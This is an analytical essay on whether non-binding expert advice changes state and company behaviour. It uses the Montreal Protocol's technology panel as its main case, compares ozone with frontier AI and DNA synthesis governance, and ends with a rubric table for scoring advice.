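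Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice that showed promise. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. This weakens the case for AI proposals that rely on governments reporting to one another.

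The review combined studies of matters as different as child labour and pollution by converting each result to a Z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its standard error. This measures how clearly researchers detected an effect, not how large it was. An average near zero can also hide a few successes. Treaties from economic organisations did better than those from UN agencies, but economic organisations mostly negotiate economic treaties, so the subject may explain the difference more than the forum does.

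The studies found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the later legal steps. If so, a non-binding text could have some of the same effect. But the same pattern would appear if governments sign when they have already begun to change.

Comparing voluntary texts with binding ones is difficult because states don't choose between them at random. Abbott and Snidal argue that softer forms of law help states deal with uncertainty, are easier to agree on, require states to give up less sovereignty, and allow compromise between states that want different things. States therefore tend to use soft law for the subjects on which agreement is hardest. If soft law shows weaker results than binding law, the difficulty of the subject may be part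 of the reason.

### When experts persuade governments

Haas calls a group of influential experts an "epistemic community" if its members share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, and a practical aim. He argues that governments turn to such groups when they are uncertain, and that the experts' influence lasts if they gain positions in ministries and international secretariats.

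A UN panel is not automatically an epistemic community under this definition. Forty people whom states approved partly for regional balance may agree on the evidence without sharing a practical aim. A few officials and scientists who have worked together for years could qualify even without a mandate.

Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) finds that atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers played a primary role in gathering information on CFCs and passing it to governments and manufacturers. However, Haas accepts in his opening essay to the same journal issue that power limits experts' influence. A case study in that issue, on economic planning after the Second World War, found that experts could agree only on matters outside the main political disputes. Haas also mentions negotiations on commodity prices, which collapsed after new knowledge convinced governments that cooperation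 would bring no joint gains. The advice influenced that outcome, but an evaluator who counted only new agreements would have missed it.

### How the ozone technology panel worked

Good advice on replacing CFCs was hard to get. In 1979, the Rand Corporation and a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences studied how far the United States could reduce its use of CFCs. Rand concluded that the largest cut possible at any price was 25%, and the academy committee concluded that it was 50%. Supporters of deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to rebut these conclusions.

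*The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, explains why the treaty's technology panel did better. The panel's organisers set it up in a hurry in late 1988 and were free to choose the participants. They formed a working group for each major type of use, such as refrigerants or solvents, and recruited mostly from companies that used the chemicals. Because negotiators distrusted the companies that made CFCs, the organisers excluded them until 1990.

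Companies sent their best people because they needed help. The treaty already required the 50% cut, and deeper cuts seemed likely. In a working group, competitors could solve problems together while protected from antitrust law. Bias was a risk, so the organisers mixed people with overlapping expertise and conflicting interests. If someone exaggerated a product's merits, a rival in the group would know enough to recognise it.

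The panel repeatedly found that users could cut ozone-depleting chemicals faster than people had thought, and it was usually right or slightly too cautious. Use of these chemicals fell by 95% in about 15 years. The approach worked less well when companies believed they could block further controls, since they then had little reason to take part seriously. It also worked less well when a finding could make or ruin a particular company, because participants held back information.

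The ozone panel's advice was non-binding, but the panel worked under a binding treaty that restricted trade with non-members. The ozone case is therefore good evidence that advice can speed up change under such a treaty, but much weaker evidence that advice works without one.

### Did governments and companies only do what they already wanted?

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, make the best case for the sceptics. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She counts the mistakes at 15 concerts in her district and 15 in a district without cuts, finds equally few in both, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, states may keep most of their promises because they mostly promise what they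 were going to do anyway.

Downs and colleagues judge a treaty by its "depth", or how far states must depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of two countries that lower tariffs, a threat to suspend cooperation for two periods can sustain a 5% cut. Even a threat to end cooperation permanently can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Advice carries no such threat, so by this logic it can obtain only very shallow changes.

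Some economists have applied the argument to ozone. *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* (Sandler and Murdoch, 1994) found that countries' CFC cuts in the late 1980s fitted what each would have done in its own interest, and suggested that the treaty might be "more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation". *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good?* (Wagner, 2009) objected that a later version of this analysis relied largely on estimated emissions, and that its main result disappeared with the figures countries had reported to UNEP. Murdoch and Sandler replied in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol* (2009) that they had used the information policymakers had at the time. That is a fair point about what governments believed, but it doesn't establish how much they had actually cut.

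Advice can change what states and companies want by changing what they know and what they expect of one another, and this is the best reply to the sceptics. Chemical manufacturers had begun research on CFC substitutes in the late 1970s but gave it up around 1981. They expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and saw little sign of regulation. If they had secretly finished the work, they would probably have filed a burst of patents as soon as governments signed the treaty, but Dugoua found that patenting rose gradually.

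By 1992, many multinational companies were phasing out the chemicals much faster than the treaty required. They had wanted something else in 1981, but since then they had learned that substitutes worked, and each could expect its competitors to face the same cuts. A sceptic who looked only at 1992 would miss this change and conclude that the stricter deadlines made no difference.

On this reply, the treaty and the panel share the credit, along with some luck. President Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, unexpectedly overruled his own administration to approve the treaty. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, also warns against treating companies as merely adapting to regulation, because their control of technology also shaped the outcome. The panel probably influenced the speed of the phase-out more than whether it happened.

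### Whether AI and biotechnology meet the same conditions

| Condition | Ozone | Frontier AI | DNA synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable harm | Yes, in the atmosphere | Partly, if states agree on what counts as an incident | Not for attacks, but tests can reveal missed orders |
| Few producers | Few makers, many users | Few at the frontier, but many people can run downloadable models | A few companies fill most orders, but hundreds exist |
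| Affordable substitutes | Doubtful in 1987, available within a decade | Safeguards for some risks | Screened DNA, which is the same product |
| Agreement among experts | Weak in 1979, strong later | Stronger on the need for tests than on the size of the risk | Broad support for screening |
| Powerful states willing to act | Yes, from 1987 | Divided | The US has acted for federally funded research, and the EU has a proposal |

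DNA synthesis comes closest to the ozone case, because a laboratory that switches to a supplier that screens its orders gets the same DNA, perhaps a day later. State weapons programmes resemble it least, because their producers are secret and a government that wants a weapon will not accept a substitute. An adviser on biotechnology should therefore expect very different results on DNA synthesis and on state weapons programmes.

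Frontier AI lies in between. A model with good safeguards can replace one without them for most customers. But if the danger comes from the capability itself, a safer substitute would have to be less capable, which a company or army competing with rivals will be reluctant to accept.

Several of the conditions for ozone were not in place at the start. UNEP records that in 1985 scientists still could not clearly distinguish CFC damage from natural variation, and substitutes were lacking. An adviser whose subject fails the test today can therefore work on the missing condition. For AI, that work could start with a shared definition of an incident.

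The usual list of conditions also omits existing or expected regulation, which Issues in Science and Technology identifies as the strongest reason for companies to take part. US DNA suppliers now have that reason, as do AI developers that must comply with the EU's AI Act. A technical group that helped them meet those rules could recruit the way the ozone panel did. The UN's AI panel started differently. Oweke recounts that governments widely agreed it needed protection from large technology companies. That makes sense for a panel that assesses risks, but a group working out which safeguards are practical would need engineers from competing companies.

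### A table for scoring advice

In the table below, 2 means direct, dated evidence, 1 means partial or indirect evidence, and 0 means none. The scores should not be added together, because three easy steps would then outweigh a real change in conduct. The last two columns record progress and credit for it separately. The filled row scores the technology experts' 1990–1992 finding that CFCs could almost disappear between 1995 and 1997.

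The finding gets only 1 for "copied" because the dates match but nothing here identifies who proposed them. It also gets 1 for harm. The World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances above Antarctica have declined by about a third since around 2000, relative to levels before the ozone hole. But WMO doesn't expect the ozone layer there to recover until about 2066, and the fall in chemicals is not a measured fall in skin cancer.

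| Advice | Noticed | Cited | Copied | Funded or enforced | Followed | Harm reduced | Best rival explanation | Credit due to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs can almost disappear by 1995–1997 | 2: members requested the panel's reports and gave it more work | 1: the 1992 decisions gave the panel a role in identifying essential uses | 1: deadline moved from 2000 to 1996 | 2: permanent fund for developing countries; trade restrictions | 2: CFC output and use fell by more than 80% within a decade | 1: fewer harmful chemicals, recovery decades away | Worsening ozone loss; companies already ahead of the rules | Some, probably for speed |
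| | | | | | | | | |
| | | | | | | | | |
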